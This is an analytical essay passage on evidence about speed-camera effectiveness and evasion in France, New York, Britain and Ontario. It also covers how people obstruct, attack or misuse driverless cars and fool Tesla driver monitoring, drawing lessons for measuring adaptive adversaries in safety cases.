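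French motorcyclists needed no skill to escape identification by the first speed cameras, which photographed only the front of a vehicle, where motorcycles carry no plate. The share of vehicles speeding fell by 60 per cent among cars but by only 36 per cent among motorcycles, according to figures from Carnis's earlier work that Amancio and colleagues reproduce. In January 2007, more than three years after the programme began, France introduced cameras that photograph both ends of a vehicle. Blais and Carnis report that this change and the addition of red-light cameras brought further gains "in some cases", for particular groups of road users.

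The casualty figures complicate this account of authorities finding a gap and closing it. Blais and Carnis associate the programme with a 39 per cent fall for motorcyclists, compared with 25.4 per cent for cars and 15.7 per cent for trucks. Motorcyclists, whom the cameras were worst at catching, seem to have gained the most. Slower cars may have hit fewer riders, and a helmet measure of March 2003 may also have helped. Whatever the reason, the number of people who can escape a penalty is a poor measure of how much safety a system has lost.

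### Cameras work in spite of adaptation

Most of the evidence suggests that speed cameras reduce speeds and crashes, even though drivers have many ways round them. Amancio and colleagues combined 13 field studies and estimated that cameras reduce average speed by 7.57 km/h (95 per cent confidence interval 4.66 to 10.48). The results varied greatly from place to place, so the average does not predict the effect at any particular site. Where researchers measured speed at the camera, it also overstates the effect on the road as a whole. A separate meta-analysis, *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps*, found about 20 per cent fewer crashes, with a smaller effect further from the camera. It also found 51 per cent fewer fatal crashes, but the cameras may not account for all of that drop, because authorities often install them after an unusually bad few years, and such places tend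 to improve anyway.

New York offers stronger evidence because the city added its cameras gradually, installing about 2,000 between 2014 and 2023. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) used this staggered rollout to separate the cameras' effect from citywide changes, with data on 700,000 collisions and 200,000 injuries. Collisions fell by an average of 5 per cent a month and injuries by 2.5 per cent, which came to 30 and 16 per cent over the first seven months.

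Drivers adapted here too, mostly as the city wanted. Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a summary from one of the researchers' institutions, reports that speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month. The city allows cameras only in school zones, and the researchers counted collisions reported to the police within 900 feet (about 275 metres) of an intersection. The study's seven months are too short to show whether the effect fades, and that radius may miss drivers who speed up further on to make up time.

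Another team tracked more than 1,800 of the city's cameras from 2019 to 2021. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that most became strongly effective within six months, as compliance gradually improved. Violations fell by 75 per cent and crashes by 14 per cent. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since speeding contributes to only about a third of road deaths in the United States, but a gap would also appear if some drivers slowed down only for the camera. Crashes are the better safety performance indicator, even though violations are easier to count and change sooner. At a few sites, the cameras made little difference in the first few months, and speeding there then rose dramatically during the pandemic.

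Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, looked directly for evidence of learning by drivers. They studied road junctions in a large city in southern China in the mid-2010s, where the authorities were installing two kinds of camera. Conventional cameras took a picture when a sensor detected one of a few offences, while advanced ones recorded video continuously and used machine learning to recognise many offences. Accidents near the advanced cameras fell by an average of 8.3 per cent, compared with junctions that had conventional cameras or none, and the reduction lasted.

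Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this to drivers learning what the new cameras could do and driving more carefully. Accidents did not move to junctions without cameras, and drivers did not pass the risk on to pedestrians. If drivers had mainly responded by working around the cameras, at least some of the danger would probably have moved. The new cameras recorded continuously and could detect many offences, which probably left drivers fewer ways to work around them. The evidence comes from one city, and because the new cameras differed from the old ones in several ways, it is hard to say which feature mattered most.

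What drivers learn seems to depend a good deal on where the cameras are and what they detect. With a single visible camera on a familiar road, drivers learn where to brake. When cameras are spread over many places or detect more kinds of offence, driving within the law becomes the easier habit. Amancio and colleagues report a similar pattern for cameras placed close together, where kangaroo jumps are less common, perhaps because repeatedly braking and accelerating is tiring.

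### Warning apps and average-speed cameras

Drivers with a phone no longer have to learn where the cameras are, because an app can announce each one. This should make manipulation easier and undo much of the benefit of hiding cameras, but there is little good evidence on how much these apps weaken speed cameras. Amancio and colleagues describe research on GPS warnings as scarce, and none of the studies they reviewed had examined how phone use changes the effect of cameras. The apps may also help, since they remind inattentive drivers of the limit.

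The evidence on average-speed cameras is better. This system, also called section control, reads each number plate at two points and calculates the vehicle's average speed from the travel time between them. Suppose the cameras are 5 kilometres apart and the limit is 100 km/h. A driver who keeps to the limit takes 180 seconds. One who covers the first 4 kilometres at 130 km/h takes 111 seconds, and must then slow to 52 km/h for the last kilometre to avoid a fine. He arrives no earlier than if he had kept to the limit. A manipulator can avoid a fine at an ordinary camera just by braking as he passes it, but doing the same at average-speed cameras gains him almost nothing.

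The crash figures fit this reasoning. *Speed cameras, section control, and kangaroo jumps* estimates that ordinary cameras reduce crashes by about 20 per cent, while average-speed cameras reduce them by 30 per cent and reduce crashes causing death or serious injury by 56 per cent. These estimates rest on only four studies. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, also ranks average-speed checks above fixed cameras in *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, but its figures for average-speed checks are identical to those above and probably come from the same analysis.

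Norwegian data add some independent support. Høye (2014), in *Evaluation of the crash effects of section control*, studied 14 sites and found that the number of people killed or severely injured between the cameras fell by 49 to 54 per cent, while injury crashes there fell by 12 to 22 per cent. In the 3 kilometres beyond the cameras, where drivers could have made up time, injury crashes fell by 46 per cent. It is odd that injury crashes fell more outside the controlled section than inside it, and the exact figure may not hold elsewhere, but there is no sign of a rebound in crashes beyond the cameras.

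Average-speed cameras remove the benefit of slowing down only near a camera, but they do not stop drivers from looking for other ways to avoid being caught. Because these cameras depend on reading the same number plate twice, a determined speeder has a reason to interfere with the plate.

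## How drivers defeat cameras, and how fast authorities catch up

Sometimes a speed camera photographs a speeding car but no fine follows because nobody can identify the car's owner. The evasion rate is the share of detected offences that end this way. In New York it seems to have risen from about 1 per cent before the pandemic to 22 per cent in early 2023, then fallen to about 13 per cent by the end of 2025. But these figures come from different counts, and evasion probably grew more slowly than they suggest.

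### What New York's figures count

The news site THE CITY obtained the earliest figures from the city's transport department through a freedom of information request. Unreadable images came to roughly 1 per cent or less of the tickets issued each month from January 2016 to March 2020, but nearly 4 per cent in December 2021. *Data*, from the transport news site Streetsblog, extended the series to the end of 2022.

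The figure of 22 per cent comes from the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* (2024), which covered only speed cameras. The comptroller is the city's elected financial watchdog. The figure is a share of all events the cameras captured, including those the contractor rejected for other reasons, such as speeding fire engines. According to a press release, the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander's Audit Finds Speed Cameras Reduce Speeding & Crashes* (2024), missing or temporary plates made up 15.3 per cent of events and obstructed plates 6.7 per cent. Some of these drivers were not evading anything, since a dealer can legitimately put a temporary plate on a newly sold car, and the obstructed group includes plates that another vehicle happened to block.

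A third count began in 2024, when the city started publishing data on speeding and red-light violations that went unpunished because the plate was unreadable (reports.jehiah.cz, *NYC DOT Rejected Speed Camera + Red Light Violations*). The most recent figures are in Streetsblog's *DOT Re-Ups With Speed Camera Operator But Temp Tags Are Still Unticketable* (2026). The city's transport department had also given a figure for October 2023 in its presentation *Automated Enforcement in NYC* (2023).

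| Period | Share | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2020 | About 1% or less | Unreadable images, relative to tickets issued | THE CITY |
| December 2021 | Nearly 4% | Same | THE CITY |
| August 2022 | 7.4% | Unreadable plates at speed, red-light and bus-lane cameras | Streetsblog |
| December 2022 | 4.7% | Same | Streetsblog |
| January to June 2023 | 22% | Missing, temporary or obstructed plates, as a share of all speed-camera events | New York City Comptroller |
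| October 2023 | About 15% | Speed-camera events the city could not turn into violations | NYC DOT |
| July 2024 | Nearly 22% | Speeding and red-light violations with an unidentifiable vehicle | Streetsblog |
| December 2025 | 13.3% | Same | Streetsblog |

Drivers' behaviour is very unlikely to have changed enough to raise the rate from 4.7 per cent in December 2022 to an average of 22 per cent over the next six months. The two counts also differ for the same period. The auditors' figures imply that the contractor rejected about 375,000 events for missing or temporary plates in the first half of 2022. If the year's events were spread evenly, that was about 8 per cent of the events in those six months, excluding covered plates. The press series includes covered plates, yet it never rose above 7.4 per cent in any month.

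Even the press figures are hard to reconcile. THE CITY reported that drivers had escaped 1.5 million tickets since March 2020. Streetsblog multiplied the monthly percentages by the number of tickets and put the lost revenue since January 2019 at no more than $38.7 million. At $50 each, that is about 774,000 tickets, roughly half THE CITY's total over a longer period. THE CITY's total includes some exempt vehicles, such as ambulances, but they seem unlikely to explain all the difference.

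### How fast evasion grew

Taken at face value, the figures for December 2021 and early 2023 imply very fast growth. The middle of the audit period is about 15 months after December 2021, so the doubling time would be

15 × ln 2 / ln(22/4) ≈ 6 months.

This calculation is wrong because the 4 per cent and the 22 per cent measure different things. Growth within each count is slower. The press series rose from 1.26 per cent in August 2019 to 4.72 per cent in August 2021, a doubling time of nearly 13 months. Growth then slowed, and the series reached 7.38 per cent a year later. The auditors' count of missing and temporary plates doubled between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. A doubling time of about a year is therefore a better estimate than six months.

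Some of that growth reflects longer camera hours more than drivers learning to evade cameras. In August 2022 the speed cameras went from operating 80 hours a week to all 168. The number of missing and temporary plates doubled over roughly the same period, so the number per hour of camera operation did not rise. Because traffic is lighter at night, such plates may still have become more common among the cars on the road, but we can't tell from the audit.

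The auditors' count had grown much faster earlier, rising about eightfold between the first halves of 2019 and 2020 and nearly threefold in the following year. But the city was installing cameras in hundreds of new school zones at the time, and more cameras photograph more unreadable plates even if drivers don't change their behavior. The pandemic also closed vehicle registration offices in many states, and sellers of fraudulent temporary tags took advantage. Some buyers may have cared more about getting around the closed offices than about evading cameras, but their tags still defeated the cameras.

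The evasion rate can also rise because other drivers commit fewer offences. According to NYC DOT, speeding violations fell by 30 per cent after the cameras began operating around the clock. In a hypothetical example, cameras record 100 offences a day, 10 of them by drivers with unreadable plates. If the other drivers cut their offences from 90 to 60, the evasion rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent even though evasion has not increased. A company that tracked deliberate interference with its driverless cars only as a share of all incidents would face the same problem, since that share would grow as its engineers fixed the other causes.

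Evasion does not seem to have cancelled the cameras' benefits. The New York City Comptroller found that the average camera site produced 123 tickets a day in 2014 and fewer than 10 in 2022. The contractor rejected 36.6 per cent of recorded events in 2022, for all reasons combined, so 10 tickets correspond to about 16 events. Even if every rejected event had been a real offence by someone hiding a plate, speeding at these sites would still have fallen by most of the reported amount. NYC DOT (2025) has since claimed in a press release that speeding fell by 94 per cent at camera locations, and that injuries and deaths fell by 14 per cent at sites that received cameras in 2022.

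### Evaders are not average drivers

In spring 2025, investigators for the New York City Council examined more than 3,500 parked vehicles in ten police precincts, which they chose because out-of-state plates accounted for a high percentage of summonses there. Of the 768 vehicles without New York plates, 530 had plates that matched the vehicle, 126 had plates that belonged to another vehicle or to none on record, 48 had temporary or dealer plates, and 64 had no plates.

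The cars with mismatched plates had on average 49 per cent more camera violations for speeding in school zones than the cars with matching plates. Their drivers had paid 16 per cent of their fines, compared with 63 per cent for the other drivers. People who already drive fast may be more likely to get a false plate, or people may drive faster once they have one. Both are probably true, but the investigators' figures cannot separate the two effects. The comparison also covers only out-of-state cars in neighbourhoods with an unusual number of them, so the 49 per cent figure can't be applied to the whole city.

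The evasion rate can also miss these cars. A camera can read a mismatched plate and the city can send a ticket, but the ticket may never reach the driver. Such a case can still count as successful enforcement in the statistics on unreadable plates. The only sign of a problem is an unpaid fine, which a different city department collects.

A safety case would underestimate the harm done by the remaining rule-breakers if it assumed they behaved like everyone else. If one driver in ten evaded the cameras and each of them sped 49 per cent more often than other drivers, that tenth would commit about 14 per cent of the offences. The true difference between the two groups may be larger, because the Council could count only offences that a camera had tied to a plate, which leaves out cars without plates.

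The worst offenders can disappear from the ticket data. Streetsblog's *The Speeding Situation in New York City Is Even Worse* reports that Transportation Alternatives, a campaign group, tracked New York City's ten most dangerous drivers by their camera tickets. Three of them stopped receiving speeding tickets, including one who had run up nearly $20,000 worth. Streetsblog thinks it much more likely that they removed or defaced their plates than that they reformed, moved away or sold their cars. A safety performance indicator based on tickets would have shown an improvement in either case.

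### Four years before the city had regular data

Evasion had been rising since 2020, but New York was slow to measure it. The transport department did not routinely publish figures on unreadable plates, and the news site THE CITY waited about eight months for figures it requested in August 2021. A local law requiring regular reports took effect on 19 November 2023, according to the New York City Administrative Code, and the data series begins in 2024.

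The department could not have investigated properly. Its contractor, Verra Mobility, decided which events to reject, and the New York City Comptroller found that the department reviewed only the accepted ones. Verra deleted the rejected images and videos after 45 days, and its contract did not require it to give the department access to them. The auditors checked 195 rejected events and found that Verra had wrongly rejected, or could not justify rejecting, 23 of them. At one camera in Brooklyn, Verra had rejected 950 of 1,031 events in a month, mostly under a category that it admitted it had misapplied. Nobody could have told from the totals alone whether Verra had misclassified the events or many drivers in the area were hiding their plates.

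The same thing could easily happen to a driverless fleet. If the software discards an encounter because it does not fit a recognised type of incident, the company loses its best evidence of a new exploit. The company should keep this evidence for longer than it takes someone to notice a pattern, which took years in New York.

Police enforcement weakened while the problem grew. THE CITY reported that officers wrote 1,280 tickets for plate-related moving violations in the first three months of 2022, down from 4,355 a year earlier. In June 2023, a police official told the City Council that arrests for forged or altered plates were on course to fall 11 per cent from 2022, despite a promised crackdown, according to Streetsblog's *NYPD's Fight Against Ghost Cars Lacks Serious Muscle* (2023). Evasion may have grown partly because drivers were less likely to be stopped.

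Authorities stepped up their response in 2024. In its *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations*, the New York City Comptroller's office credits its audit with prompting a joint city and state task force. That July, the transport department sought bids for a new camera contract that would use newer technology to catch obscured plates, according to Streetsblog's *DOT Seeks New Camera Enforcement Contractor to Better Catch Obscured License Plates* (2024).

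### What the response achieved

The share of offences in which the cameras could not identify the vehicle fell from nearly 22 per cent in July 2024 to 13.3 per cent in December 2025. Over 17 months, this gives a halving time of

17 × ln 2 / ln(22/13.3) ≈ 23 months.

Compared with the one-year doubling time, this decline is only weak evidence that authorities repair the damage half as fast as drivers cause it. The decline runs from summer to winter, and motorcycles, which are often hard to identify, are mostly a summer problem, so some of it may be seasonal. The department's own figure for October 2023 was already about 15 per cent, so if the definitions are similar, the rate barely improved in two years.

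The number of unidentifiable vehicles, however, fell much faster than their share. Streetsblog reports that vehicles with temporary tags triggered the cameras 52,003 times in July 2024, or 6.84 per cent of all triggers, and 12,775 times in December 2025, or 3.2 per cent. These figures imply that total triggers dropped from about 760,000 to 400,000 a month. Offences by unidentifiable vehicles must then have fallen by about two thirds, halving roughly every ten months. Winter probably contributed to this drop too. The evidence that the city took about four years to get regular data is much stronger than the evidence for any difference between how fast drivers evaded the cameras and how fast authorities caught up.

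Verra's replacement of older cameras with newer ones, which Streetsblog credits for the fall in the rate, is probably only part of the explanation. If the totals include temporary tags, as the auditors' did, about two fifths of the improvement came from a decline in those tags, which better cameras did not cause. The cameras could already read the tags, but the city could not send a ticket because other states do not give it access to the registration details, and many of the tags were fake. The number of temporary tags fell after several states made it harder for dealers to issue fraudulent ones.

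Verra won the new contract, worth $998 million over five years, in early 2026 and still could not obtain those details. Unregistered motorcycles were the largest group of unidentifiable vehicles in December 2025, and a better camera would not help identify them either.

The effect of police action was less obvious. The city's task force reported more than 4,000 impounded vehicles, 40,000 summonses and 900 arrests in 2024, according to Streetsblog's *GHOSTING*. But the following spring, the Council's investigators still described out-of-state cars with false plates as a persistent, citywide problem. The Council had no earlier survey to compare with, so the problem might have been worse without the task force.

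The state also carried out more than 100 unannounced stings at bridges and tunnels over two years. Streetsblog reports that these cut the rate of unreadable plates by 20 per cent, but doesn't specify which rate. The agency that runs the city's tolled bridges reported a rate of only 0.9 per cent in 2022, which is low partly because its equipment needs to read a plate only when a car has no electronic toll tag. A 20 per cent cut in that rate would be a small gain compared with the same cut in the city's rate. The stings have continued, and News 12's *Troopers seize more than 200 vehicles in ghost plates crackdown* (2026) reports that state police seized more than 200 vehicles in one operation on the Mario Cuomo Bridge.

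Meanwhile, the sellers have changed their products. A 2022 city law banned the sale of materials that hide plates, but Streetsblog found sellers advertising them openly on social media. Others now offer New Yorkers genuine-looking registrations from another state, and market them as an improvement on the fake temporary tags that the authorities had learned to look for. Adaptive adversaries change their methods in response to enforcement, unlike a driver who just happens to have a dirty plate. A fall in one method of evasion is therefore an improvement only if other methods don't rise to replace it, so the city would need to track them together, including the mismatched plates that its cameras can read.

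One state bill would put an encrypted radio chip in every new registration sticker, so that an agency could identify a car without reading its plate. Its sponsors argue that most drivers lack the skill to defeat such a chip. That may be true, but most drivers who use false plates buy them rather than make them, so a chip is more likely to raise the price of evasion than to end it. Another proposal would fit speed limiters to the cars of the worst offenders, which would restrain the car directly instead of relying on a fine. But the state would first have to identify those cars, and some of their drivers have already stopped appearing in the ticket records.

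Catching evaders also has drawbacks. *Obstructed Justice*, by the anti-surveillance campaign group S.T.O.P., argues that traffic cameras have made hiding a plate seem normal in New York and have led to many more police stops over plates, especially in non-white neighbourhoods. If evasion brings roadside stops back, the city loses part of the advantage of automated enforcement.

### Britain's one driver in fifteen

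British politicians and newspapers often repeat the claim that one driver in fifteen is evading cameras. It appeared again in September 2026 in Jervis's *New AI ANPR camera tech exposes UK 'ghost' number plate epidemic*, a magazine article about new police equipment. ANPR, or automatic number plate recognition, is the technology cameras use to read plates.

The best-known source for the figure is *Ghosts on the road* (2025), a December report from the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Transport Safety, a group of members of parliament. The group attributes the figure to "recent reports" rather than its own measurements, in a passage reproduced in *UK's flawed number plates system "a threat to national security"*, an article by the number plate dealer Regtransfers. An earlier official *Letter to Secretary of State for Transport* attributes it to "one recent estimate". None of these documents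 describes a survey, sample or method.

The sources also differ on what the one-in-fifteen figure counts. According to the letter, one in fifteen drivers may be using technology to defeat the cameras. According to the passage from the parliamentary report, one in fifteen plates may be illegible to the cameras. In a summary of the same report, the figure is the share of vehicles with modified plates that break the rules. Cameras can still read some plates that break the rules, and they can fail to read a muddy plate whose owner has done nothing wrong. Without the original measurement, the figure is weak evidence of deliberate evasion.

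A more useful figure from the same parliamentary report is that 10 to 15 per cent of traffic offences in London, or about 13,000 a month, were rejected because of unreadable plates. This is close to New York's latest rate, though it too includes plates that are unreadable by accident. It could be consistent with the estimate that one driver in fifteen, or 6.7 per cent, is an evader, if evaders commit about twice as many offences as other people, but that estimate has no known origin, so the comparison is unreliable.

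Britain's response is at an earlier stage than New York's. More than 34,000 businesses are registered to supply number plates, and the parliamentary group wants to cut that number sharply, standardise plate design and raise penalties. A motoring organisation, an insurers' body and the plate manufacturers' association funded the inquiry, and established manufacturers could gain from rules that remove their smaller competitors, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong. The government has since funded a national policing centre to pursue illegal plates, according to the Department for Transport's *Crackdown on illegal number plates with new government funded roads policing team*.

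### When people destroy the cameras

A driver who hides a plate avoids only his own fine, while destroying a camera removes the risk for every driver who passes it, including those who would not break the law to avoid a ticket. If six cameras in ten stop working, an ordinary speeder's chance of passing a working one falls by 60 per cent. A 22 per cent evasion rate, as in New York, does not lower that chance for drivers with readable plates.

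France came close to this situation in the winter of 2018–19. The government had cut the speed limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h in July 2018, and the yellow vest protests against fuel taxes and living costs began that November. Within two months, protesters had disabled about 60 per cent of the country's fixed speed cameras. The interior minister announced the figure, so drivers across the country learned that any given camera probably wasn't working. This may have led some to speed up even where their local camera was intact, whereas in Hampshire, warning signs without cameras had slowed drivers who believed they could be caught.

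In February 2019, 253 people died on the roads of mainland France, 17 per cent more than in February 2018. Officials partly blamed the destruction of the cameras. Laurent Carnis, who had previously evaluated the French programme, cautioned that the month's exceptionally mild weather could also have contributed. Good weather brings out more traffic, particularly motorcycles.

Chance is another possible explanation. The increase was 37 deaths, and random variation alone would typically make two such months differ by about 22. Deaths for the whole of 2019 were almost the same as in 2018, but the lower speed limit applied for only half of 2018, which may have hidden some of the harm. Losing the cameras probably led to more deaths, because much evidence shows that cameras prevent crashes, but data from one February is not enough to estimate how many.

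The evasion rate would not have shown any of this, because it includes only detected offences and a burnt-out camera detects none. A city could lose most of its cameras and report the same rate as before. Any report of how often people defeat a machine therefore also needs to state how many of the machines are still working.

After London's mayor extended a charge on older, more polluting vehicles to the whole city in August 2023, opponents also organised attacks on the cameras that enforce it, damaging or stealing hundreds. The authorities repaired or replaced the cameras and kept the charge. Most vehicles already met the emission standard, so most drivers had nothing to gain from the attacks, even if they sympathised.

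Ontario banned speed cameras from November 2025. Vandals in Toronto had repeatedly cut them down, including one on the same street several times, and the premier, Doug Ford, had called them a cash grab. Months before the ban, researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and Toronto Metropolitan University had reported that cameras near the city's schools cut the share of drivers who were speeding by 45 per cent. The cameras reduced speeding as intended, and better number plates or sturdier poles would not have answered the complaint that the fines were unfair.

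## How people obstruct, misuse and deceive driverless vehicles and robots

Driverless cars are easier to defeat than speed cameras. A driver who wants to escape a camera has to slow down, hide a plate or cut down a pole, but a driverless car will stop, by design, for almost anyone who stands in front of it. Most of the people who have interfered with these cars since 2023 have relied only on this behaviour, using traffic cones, their own cars and their bodies. They have mostly caused delay, and the serious cases are those in which somebody was inside the driverless car.

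### Blocking the car

In July 2023, California regulators were about to decide whether the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise could expand their services in San Francisco. Safe Street Rebel, a local group that campaigns against cars and for cycling and public transport, wanted to draw attention to the vote, so its members rode around at night putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty driverless cars. Each car flashed its lights and stayed put until somebody removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) reports dozens of these incidents over a few months.

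A reporter for Mission Local (2023) went out with four of the protesters and saw them stop three cars in an hour and a half. On their best night that week they stopped about ten, and they sometimes stopped the same car twice. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time and Cruise had 300 at night, so ten cars was about 2.5 per cent of the total. Company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes. The protest therefore barely affected the service. It won the group a lot of publicity, but the regulators still approved the expansion.

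The protesters had rules to limit the harm. They avoided bus stops, cars in the middle of an intersection, and cones that were marking real hazards. They also tried to leave occupied cars alone, and in their video, quoted in Fortune (2023), they told viewers to make sure the car was empty. But the dark windows made it hard to see inside, and one night a woman in a Waymo swore at them as they tried to cone it. After that they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure nobody was inside. A passenger's safety therefore depended on the protesters noticing that the car was occupied, and people who copy them may not follow these rules.

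A stopped car can also obstruct emergency services. Before the protest, San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue operations. Neither KQED nor Mission Local describes a coned car delaying an ambulance, but the protest added stopped cars to streets where driverless cars were already known to interfere with rescues.

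Neither Waymo nor Cruise explained to KQED's reporter why a cone disabled its cars. Waymo told Mission Local that the group misunderstood how the cars work, and called the protest vandalism. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, had studied open-source driving software and found that ordinary objects on the road could make it halt abruptly or swerve, partly because developers program it to be as cautious as possible. His findings do not cover either company's software, but they are consistent with a cone disabling the cars.

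Some people put out cones for practical reasons rather than in protest. In October 2025, a San Francisco resident used them to keep Waymos out of a dead-end street after complaints to the city had apparently failed. Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours* describes a sign asking human drivers to put the cones back after passing, so that they would keep blocking the Waymos. The resident acted strategically but without malice, wanting a quieter street and having worked out that the cars would not drive past a cone.

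Since September 2026, when Waymo began offering rides in Denver, a man there has repeatedly stopped a Toyota Corolla in front of its cars, trapped them with traffic cones and thrown eggs at them. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) puts the number of incidents at about 30. Nobody has publicly identified the man. The Corolla belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) suggests that he may resent the competition, which is plausible but only a guess.

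Denver's prosecutors said they did not believe a crime had taken place, because the eggs did no damage. Waymo disagrees, since it has had to take cars out of service to clean them. Tangermann puts the total cost at roughly $2,000, which would be less than $70 per incident, but Stumpf's wording could mean up to $2,000 per car. The prosecutors are still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to make him stop.

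Their reasoning concerns the eggs, but the cones matter more for safety, because a car that cannot move in downtown traffic is a hazard even if it is undamaged. If Waymo recorded interference only when it led to damage or a criminal charge, all 30 incidents could be missing from its safety performance indicators. It is also too early to call the man an adaptive adversary. According to the available accounts, his method still works, so he has had no reason to change it.

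### Attacks on occupied cars

One night in January 2026, a man crossed the street in front of a Waymo in San Francisco, turned back and began screaming at it. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. One of them, Doug Fulop, called Waymo's support line. Staff told him that they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. The man stepped away when bystanders distracted him by cheering him on, and the car was able to drive off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

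On 9 May 2026, two men stopped another Waymo in the city's Marina District while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. One of them held the bumper, and the car stayed where it was while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* reports that support staff declined Watson's request to move the car. Watson reported a possible cut from the glass, said he had feared for his life, and later sought therapy. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he was trapped for about ten minutes and could not sound the horn.

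The police classified the Marina attack as malicious mischief. Watson asked Waymo for the car's video, but the company refused, saying he had given no proper legal justification. According to Barmann, the police cannot seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wants to press charges. The public account of the attack therefore comes mainly from Watson, although the attack he describes closely resembles the January case. In a separate case in 2025, the authorities charged a man with felony vandalism over four incidents involving Waymos.

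These attackers rely on the same behaviour as the cone protesters. Hoodline (2026) lists several earlier San Francisco cases in which the car stopped and stayed put when people came close. In one, from 2024, a man covered the sensors of a car with passengers inside. In February of that year, a crowd in Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and threw a lit firework into it. The car had no good way to distinguish the men with the bumper from a harmless protester, and its makers could not just let it push forward, because the person in front might be drunk, confused or asking for help.

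A taxi driver who felt threatened would probably reverse or edge away. Philip Koopman, whose work on safety cases appears earlier, told Gazetteer SF (*Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*) that human drivers act as "the captain of the ship" and that nobody has taken over that role in a robotaxi. He doubts that call-centre staff could help by driving the cars remotely, since they would need longer to understand the situation than the passenger has. His concern is reasonable for a sudden attack, but less so for attacks that last six or ten minutes.

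Some passengers who have been harassed in driverless cars still prefer them to cars with human drivers. In 2024, two men blocked Amina Green's car while they harassed her. She concluded that a Waymo was safer than ride-hailing, where drivers had made her uncomfortable. In Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's car, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. He said that he had felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

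The protection lasts only while the doors stay shut and the windows stay intact. In one incident that Gazetteer SF describes, women who got out while men were jumping on their car were then locked out of it. In another, a man tried the door handle of a Waymo waiting at a traffic light, knocked on the window and waved a knife, then walked off. In late 2024, Gazetteer SF searched for reports of a violent assault or robbery of a robotaxi passenger and found none. The May 2026 attack came closer to one than any incident Gazetteer SF listed.

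### Misuse by riders and drivers

Riders can misuse a driverless car because no driver is there to object. On a Friday evening in June 2026, a witness in Santa Monica photographed boys sitting on the open window ledges of a Waymo as it drove through rush-hour traffic. She thought those in the back were about 15 and the one in front about 10, and said one was taking selfies. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Teens seen hanging out of Waymo in busy SoCal traffic* (2026), she called Waymo and learned that the company could shut the car down, but the car kept driving. She followed it for several blocks, and nobody appears to have been hurt.

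The car stops readily for a person beside it, yet it kept going with children hanging out of its windows, although a fall into traffic could easily have killed one of them. Almost any human driver would have pulled over. A safety case for this car would need evidence that it detects such behaviour and that someone acts on a warning from outside the car. Teenagers showing off in a car is among the most foreseeable kinds of misuse, so the car's makers could not treat it as exotic.

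*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found police reports of suspects using Waymos to get away after alleged thefts. These suspects want only an ordinary trip, and the car drives safely, so this is mainly a problem for the police unless officers try to stop the car.

Devices that fool driver monitoring are more dangerous, because they let drivers stop supervising a system that depends on them for its safety. The best-documented examples involve Tesla, whose driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes by itself but requires the driver to watch the road and take over when needed. Some owners treat these cars as driverless, though they are not.

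For years, Tesla checked attention mainly through the steering wheel, and sellers offered weights that made it seem as if someone was holding it. In June 2018 the American road safety regulator sent a cease-and-desist letter to the maker of one, the Autopilot Buddy (Fleishman, 2018, *Device That Fools Tesla’s Autopilot Is in Government’s Crosshairs*). Copies stayed on sale. Tesla then began using a cabin camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. By June 2026, sellers on Chinese shopping sites were selling small plastic heads to put in front of that camera for $20 to $50, and screens that show blinking eyes. One owner reportedly drove for half an hour without an alert while eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other.

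Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026) calls this trade an arms race. The drivers and their suppliers fit the definition of an adaptive adversary, because they changed their method when Tesla countered the old one. Few of them need any skill, since they can buy the new method as easily as drivers in New York buy a false plate.

Electrek lists several crashes and near misses while Tesla's software was driving, but does not link any of them to a decoy. The American regulator had identified 80 traffic violations by the software, including running red lights and crossing into the wrong lane. Using a plastic head as a decoy is still dangerous, because an attentive driver could prevent some of these violations.

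*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, August 2026) describes drivers who post clips of themselves sleeping, working on a laptop or playing video games while the car drives. One boasted that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera. The clips show that drivers can get past the monitoring, but not how many do. People who want attention post the most striking behaviour they can, and may stage some of it, while a driver who fools the camera with a decoy to read email has good reason not to film it.

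### Fifty orders at once

In July 2025, about 50 people gathered at dusk by a dead-end street in San Francisco, each ordered a Waymo at the same moment, and didn't get in when the cars arrived. The organiser, Riley Walz, a software engineer known for pranks, called it a DDoS (distributed denial of service), an attack that overwhelms a website with requests. Each person paid a $5 no-show fee, or about $250 in total (SFist, 2025). Waymo stopped offering rides in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025) until the next morning (Hong, 2026).

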